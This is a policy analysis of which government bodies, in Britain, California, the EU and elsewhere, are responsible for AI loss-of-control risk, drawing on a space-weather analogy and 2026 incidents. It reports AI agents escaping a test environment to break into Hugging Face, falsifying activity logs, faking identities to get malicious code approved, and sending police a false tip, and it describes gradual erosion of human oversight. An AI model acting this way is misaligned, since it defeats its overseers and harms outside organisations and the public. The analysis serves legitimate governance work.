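The clearest change was to the remit, since as late as March Narayan had named no mechanism for coordinating preparations for loss of control. But some older work may have been lost in the move. The fact sheet on the reorganisation lists no new owner for DSIT's AI Risk Register, which Jarvis had said contained loss-of-control scenarios.

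The Treasury still funds the institute, wherever it sits in government. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to spread the benefits of AI across the country, help British AI firms grow, and protect the country from threats. Safety therefore still competes with growth for attention, as it did in DSIT.

The institute's new position may have helped its warnings reach the prime minister. In November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to Burnham. When the institute was in DSIT, they would probably have gone through the technology secretary. The institute's own web page for the letter still described the institute as part of DSIT.

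The reorganisation may not have caused these changes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the same month that Burnham abolished DSIT, and any government would have paid more attention to AI agents afterwards. California's governor asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that autumn without moving AI into his own office. Britain also had a new prime minister with his own priorities, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers now want to use against loss of control, had been before Parliament since 2025. The reorganisation determined which department announced the new activity, but the break-ins probably prompted most of it.

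Four months is also too short to judge a new structure. In December the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* discussed what Burnham's government can do to handle the risks of AI, so the think tank evidently didn't think the reorganisation had settled the question. Better evidence would be something the summer's incidents affected less, such as whether other departments do what the coordinating department asks.

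### Severe space weather

The National Audit Office collected this kind of evidence for severe space weather, another rare risk that involves several departments. The worst solar storm on record, in 1859, disrupted the telegraph. A similar storm today could ground aircraft for weeks, cut off electricity in some areas and interfere with satellites. The government puts the chance of a severe event at 5% to 25% over five years, and the Met Office, the national weather service, estimated that one would cost about £9 billion.

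The energy department used to coordinate preparations for space weather, with half of one full-time post. In 2023 it asked other departments to summarise the plans for 14 sectors and received six replies. Only the aviation reply described specific planning for space weather. The next year the energy department asked for full plans and provided guidance, but again got few replies. Senior officials often didn't come to its meetings. Departments said they had other priorities, too few staff or no good way of reaching the companies in a sector.

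No team was responsible for the risk of particles from the sun damaging computer chips. The energy department began looking for a team to assess and plan for this risk in August 2023, but more than two years later, neither the department nor DSIT had found one that would agree to do it.

The energy department held three discussion exercises in 2024. They showed, among other things, that nobody had arranged to warn local emergency planners about a severe storm. The department intended to follow them with a full simulation with industry, but officials postponed it because most of the plans weren't ready to test.

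In December 2025 the then prime minister, Starmer (2025), formally gave the coordinating role to DSIT, which already oversaw the Met Office. He argued that managing all space risks in one department would be more efficient. The energy department would still protect the power supply. DSIT increased the staff to two full-time posts. But the handover had already caused disruption. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the main steering group met between December 2024 and November 2025, and officials suspended the working group below it for most of that time.

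The auditors finished their interviews in the month of the formal transfer, so they couldn't judge whether DSIT did better. DSIT was abolished seven months later, and the government's fact sheet on the abolition doesn't mention space weather.

This history supports both sides. The electricity and aviation sectors had the most developed plans, and both have operators and officials who know the hazard well, which favours leaving the planning to specialists. But the energy department couldn't get the other sectors to catch up, which favours a coordinator with more authority. The half-time post suggests another possible reason those sectors lagged, which is that hardly anyone was working on the problem.

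DSIT was supposed to call on COBR when a solar storm became too much for one department to coordinate, but the auditors expect that this would usually happen too late for preventive steps such as closing airspace. Companies may also refuse to act before they see damage, because shutting down is expensive. Disconnecting a data centre to stop an AI agent would raise the same difficulty, and officials might have less warning. The Met Office can often see a solar eruption at least 18 hours before it reaches the Earth, though it can't reliably estimate the strength until about half an hour before. Nobody has a comparable forecast for an agent, which could also change its behaviour when people tried to stop it.

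### Four designs

Britain or another country could organise the work in several ways, and some of them fit together.

| Design | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | Who employs the experts, and whom a developer has to deal with | Who keeps hospitals and power stations running in an emergency |
| A lead department with named supporters | Who coordinates, and which team is responsible for each sector | What happens if a supporter doesn't do its part |
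| A central taskforce | Who can take a dispute to the prime minister | Who does the routine work, and what happens when the prime minister loses interest |
| A shared reporting hub | Where companies and the public send reports | Who acts on them |

A single agency would make most sense if Parliament also gave it legal powers over developers, as Congress did with nuclear reactors. Without those powers, it would be a larger version of the AI Security Institute. The agency would also have to rely on other ministries once an incident spread beyond computers, so emergencies would still require one of the other designs.

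Britain normally puts one department in charge of a risk, with others supporting it. This system can fail, as space weather shows. The official guidance for lead departments dates from 2004 and sets no minimum standards. The Cabinet Office planned to publish new expectations by the summer of 2026. For AI, these could name a team in each department, set a deadline for its plan and require the lead department to tell Parliament which teams missed it. The list of teams would also need a rule for risks that no team wants to take on, such as giving them to the lead department until another team accepts them.

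The AI Security Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2023 that taskforce was part of DSIT, but its chair reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. A government can therefore let experts report directly to the prime minister without moving them out of a ministry. The new AI Taskforce is in the right place to settle disputes about safety, but its published purpose is mainly to promote AI, so Vallance would have to make sure it also deals with the risks.

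Aviation offers a model for a reporting hub. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator pays for the system but doesn't run it, so people are more willing to report their own errors. An AI hub could take reports from developers, hospitals and server companies, and notice when several of them had seen the same agent. But in an emergency there isn't time to remove the names, so the hub would need a separate, fast route to the people who could contain an agent. One of the other designs would have to specify who those people are.

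The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says the government lacks the power to step in during an AI crisis, and none of these designs would by itself provide it. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises the think tank's related argument that British safeguards depend heavily on companies' voluntary promises. A taskforce chair or the head of an agency or lead department could ask a developer to shut down a model, but all of them would need the same statute to compel a developer that refused.

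A new law takes time, but the Cabinet Office could test now how much influence its authority gives it over departments. It could ask those responsible for the same 14 sectors how they would respond to an escaped AI agent, and count the replies. AI gets far more attention than solar storms, so a few more replies than the six about solar storms wouldn't prove much. If the Cabinet Office also got only six, moving AI to the centre of government would have done little for the ministries' preparations.

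## Does loss of control fall between the categories?

Officials who were asked about an escaped AI agent could reply, with some justification, that it wasn't their responsibility. The argument that loss of control belongs to nobody extends that reply to the whole of government:

1. A national risk register needs a scenario with a beginning, an end and a likelihood, and planners can't supply these for loss of control.
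2. Security agencies look for an adversary.
3. Product and consumer law needs a product on sale or a buyer with a complaint.
4. Workplace law counts injured workers.
5. Science ministries can study a model but can't compel its developer to do anything.
6. So if an AI system gets out of control and there is no enemy, buyer or casualty, no part of government is responsible.

The conclusion depends on the list of categories being complete. The list omits emergency planning, licensing and the prime minister's office, but adding them would not change the conclusion. Emergency offices plan for consequences whatever the cause, but an agent that only copies itself to another server has no consequences for them to manage. A licence could cover work inside a laboratory, but Britain, the EU and the United States have not introduced one. A prime minister's office can take up any problem but can't give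 orders to companies.

A more serious weakness is that the premises describe what agencies usually do. Legislators can write an exception into a statute, and some have.

### What the rules now cover

As far as outsiders can tell, Britain's public risk register has no entry for loss of control. But the government had written loss-of-control scenarios for its separate AI Risk Register. An entry in the public register would put no duty on AI developers, so its absence matters more to hospitals and councils than to AI companies.

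In Britain, at least, security work no longer seems to require an enemy. In his statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, Narayan described AI agents that had gone well beyond the tasks their operators set. He warned that AI capabilities could pose a significant risk to national security if they advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, and he did not mention an enemy. The British government is considering new protections in the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to judge the security of essential services. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, still selects models by their hacking ability. Whether security work requires an enemy is therefore partly each government's choice.

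Britain fits the premise about products better. According to a parliamentary answer on AI safety, the government wants to regulate most AI at the point of use, which a model still in testing has barely reached. The EU's code makes developers assess loss of control, but their duties depend on placing a model on the market. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) does not require a sale. Under its definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Ziosi and colleagues report that the act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so this approach may spread.

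California can also act without an incident. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

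The premise about workplaces is the most accurate. Even the section of California's labour code that protects staff who report dangers treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The text on FindLaw is broader in other ways. It covers models below the frontier threshold, and it counts property damage when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, though not when the damage results from a loss of control.

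Science ministries have power in some countries but not in others. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to Britain's AI Security Institute. By contrast, South Korea's science ministry can order a company to suspend a service.

The conclusion is therefore too strong. California's emergency office (Cal OES), New York's new AI office and the European AI Office all administer rules that name loss of control, but none of those rules clearly required a developer to report what happened in the summer of 2026.

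### Three ways to miss a failure

A government can miss a failure because no rule names it, because a rule names it but sets the threshold too high, or because the agency that hears about it has no power to act. Each problem needs a different solution.

A missing name is the easiest problem to fix. The EU code includes loss of control in a list of risks that developers must assess. This still required an agreed definition, but a rough one was enough to start with.

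Lowering a threshold puts a greater burden on the agency, which has to read more reports, many of them trivial. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act was never meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. That is reasonable, since an emergency office has no use for a report about a stolen laptop. But legislators could exclude minor incidents like that and still cover cases where an AI agent breaks into another company without human direction.

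Power is the hardest to add because companies have the most to lose. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, whereas the laws in California and New York bind only developers. This matters for containment because the owner of a server may be the only one who can quickly cut off an agent running on it.

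Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed bill would have covered OpenAI's breach. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. Still, an audit requirement would have given the state information that didn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The governor's September 2026 order revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

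The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, has four definitions of a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers would be listed in a public federal register. These rules would largely solve the threshold problem. But *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the government would receive a lot of information and could still act only on large events.

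### The incidents of 2026

Companies and governments disclosed many AI incidents between July and October 2026. Meta's AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Mission Local. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Four groups of incidents are the most useful for testing the rules. All four began in testing, development or internal use, and nobody is known to have been injured.

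- OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.
- Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three that the company disclosed in July.
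- Agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs, and its investigators found no resulting harm.
- Anthropic's models overstepped limits on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. In one July case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

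Narayan's statement covered the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, but came a month before the false tip became public. He argued that existing security measures could have prevented the incidents, and said that every organisation affected had met the cyber security standards in its jurisdiction. Both claims can be true if the failures were mainly those of the people running the agents. Cyber security law mostly puts duties on the organisations that an agent might attack, so enforcing it more strictly might have changed little.

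The institute's incident involved a kind of failure that SB 53 does not name. The act covers deception "against the frontier developer", meaning the company that built the model, but the agents in the institute's test deceived strangers by creating fake identities to win approval for malicious code. A model that lied to the public but was honest with its developer would not meet the act's definition, however many people it fooled. The act also puts the duty to report on the developer, so a government body that tests somebody else's model has no duty to report.

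The false tip is another example. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune, so it took up no police time. It injured nobody and didn't deceive Anthropic. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and may not have used enough computing power in training to count as a frontier model under SB 53. For models below that level, the act encourages reports but doesn't require them, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A person who knowingly sent police a false tip could face prosecution, but criminal law, like intelligence work, focuses on people's intentions, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip.

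Better definitions and lower thresholds also can't solve the problem of delay. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News. A more plausible tip could have misled investigators for all of that time. Anthropic took even longer to find one of its four cyber incidents, which happened in January but wasn't discovered until August because the company's first search had missed a set of records.

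The reporting deadlines in California and New York don't start until a developer has found evidence of an incident, so neither would have made Anthropic search sooner. The institute noticed its own incident within about three days, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It has since decided to watch such tests as they run. A rule requiring developers to do the same would probably have saved more time than a shorter reporting deadline.

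### Who had to report the OpenAI breach

The Hugging Face breach is a good case for comparing the rules because it involved a clear loss of control and a victim, but no injuries. The table shows how the rules would have applied if New York's act and Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in force at the time.

| Rules | Was it reportable? | To whom, and how fast | What the recipient could order |
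|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Officials said no, but the deception clause may cover it | Cal OES, within 15 days of discovery | Nothing; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same doubt, because the definitions are nearly the same | The new AI office, within 72 hours | No halt to the model; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Disputed, because the models were in testing | European AI Office, "without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Documents, access, corrections or removal from the EU market |
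| British law today | No specific duty on AI developers | Nobody | Nothing; the AI Security Institute can ask |
| Britain's cyber bill | Not by OpenAI as a developer; by the victim if the bill covered it | A regulator, within 24 hours | Better security at the victim, not changes to the model |
| US voluntary testing framework | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| US consumer protection | No duty to report | Nobody | The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and sue |
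| US workplace safety | No, because no worker was hurt | Nobody | Nothing relevant to the model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No clear duty for this kind of incident | Science ministry, if its risk-management duties applied | Corrections or suspension of a service |

California's entry is the most doubtful, because later evidence strengthened the case for applying the deception clause. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the incident, published a report. According to Mission Local, the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. Most of the clause seems to fit, since false logs mislead the people who monitor a system and the act's exception for tests of deception shouldn't apply to a test of hacking.

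The remaining question is whether the breach showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Hundreds of agents attacked a company without human direction, which is some evidence that it had, but the modest damage and the reduced safeguards are evidence against. Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that the breach hadn't met the threshold. The report came out about two weeks later, so Cal OES officials may not have known about the false logs at the time. California's attorney general, who enforces the act, has announced an investigation and could reach a different conclusion.

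It would also be hard to say when OpenAI's 15 days began. The company acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. But the investigators had access only to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits.

Only the European AI Office and South Korea's ministry could order changes to a model without first going to court, and neither was in a good position to do so in July. The AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August, and South Korea was in a grace period with exceptions only for serious harm. Whoever received a perfect incident report in July could therefore have studied it, but probably could not have made OpenAI stop.

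### Who actually found out

Governments learned much more than the table suggests they were entitled to know. OpenAI informed the American and British testing institutes and the European AI Office. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI sent the AI Office a formal report that the Act may not have required. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had affected and briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. Britain's institute contacted the people its agents had targeted and worked with GitHub, the platform the agents had used, to remove what they left behind.

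This is the best evidence against the claim that no agency is responsible for loss of control. Companies told several agencies, and those agencies responded. The victims also found out, although SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell them.

But voluntary disclosure was incomplete. OpenAI filed a formal European report about Hugging Face but, according to Euractiv, not about the RubyGems incident. The Act's vague threshold for a serious incident may explain the difference. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.

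Herbosch and Bastians believe that the EU's rules covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future ones. The breach was unusually easy to connect to the European market because the victim was well known and had customers in Europe. An agent that escaped from an American laboratory and rented a server under a false name might do no visible damage in Europe. The legal case for reporting that escape would be much weaker, even if it were a more serious loss of control.

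### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The incidents described above were sudden losses of control. In each one, investigators could later find in the records the moment when an agent did something it was not supposed to do. In a gradual loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back in practice, even if no single handover was a mistake.

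Suppose that engineers at an AI company check every change that its models make to its software. Because the models are good, the share of changes the engineers check falls by a tenth each quarter, to 66% after one year and 28% after three. Nobody would notice a sharp fall in any quarter, and the software might improve throughout. But if the models then began to introduce a hidden flaw, the engineers would be unlikely to find it, and they might have forgotten how to fix it.

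The figures are invented, but the institute's incident includes a small real example. Its staff had allowed agents open internet access during cyber tests for some time, because they considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. They concede they "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The staff's control weakened as the models became more capable and the arrangement stayed the same, but there was no incident to report until 25 July.

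Gradual loss of control fits the British label of chronic risk well, because any start date or five-year likelihood given to it would be artificial. The argument's premise about registers is therefore most accurate for gradual loss of control, and the chronic label is a sensible answer to that premise.

Many of the tools depend on an event, and a gradual loss of control may not include one. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it can't apply that deadline to a trend with no clear beginning. Emergency ministers would have no reason to meet, and an inspector would find no defect on any particular day. Even a very low reporting threshold wouldn't help, because there may be nothing to measure against it until control is already lost.

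Regular reporting suits the problem better because nobody would have to decide whether an incident had happened. In the risk summaries they must already send Cal OES, the state could ask large developers to include a few figures that can be compared over time, such as the share of AI-written changes that a person checked, or how long the company could work without its agents. But the figures would be of little use if nobody at Cal OES had the authority to respond when they got worse.

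Such figures will matter most if AI companies automate their own research. The directors of Britain's institute have warned the prime minister that companies use AI to build their next models. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to respond to the possibility that AI takes over AI research completely. A laboratory might reach that point through hundreds of reasonable decisions to let an agent do one more task.

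Drills could also help, though they would differ from drills for an escape. Hospital staff, for example, could practice noticing a bad decision by an AI system, overruling it, and making sure the correction lasted. If they couldn't do this in a drill, they would have evidence of gradual loss of control before anyone was hurt. Switching off the AI tools for a day to see whether staff could still schedule operations would be less useful, because it would only measure dependence. Hospitals can depend completely on something without losing control of it, as they do with electricity.

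The two kinds can also make each other worse, because people who rely on AI to supervise AI may be slower to notice an escape. After Anthropic found its fourth cyber incident, it widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' activity. Automated scanning picked out 9.2 million for a closer look, far more than its staff could read, so Anthropic had Claude review them and had to rely largely on its judgement of whether Claude had misbehaved. Anthropic found no other cases as severe as the four already known.
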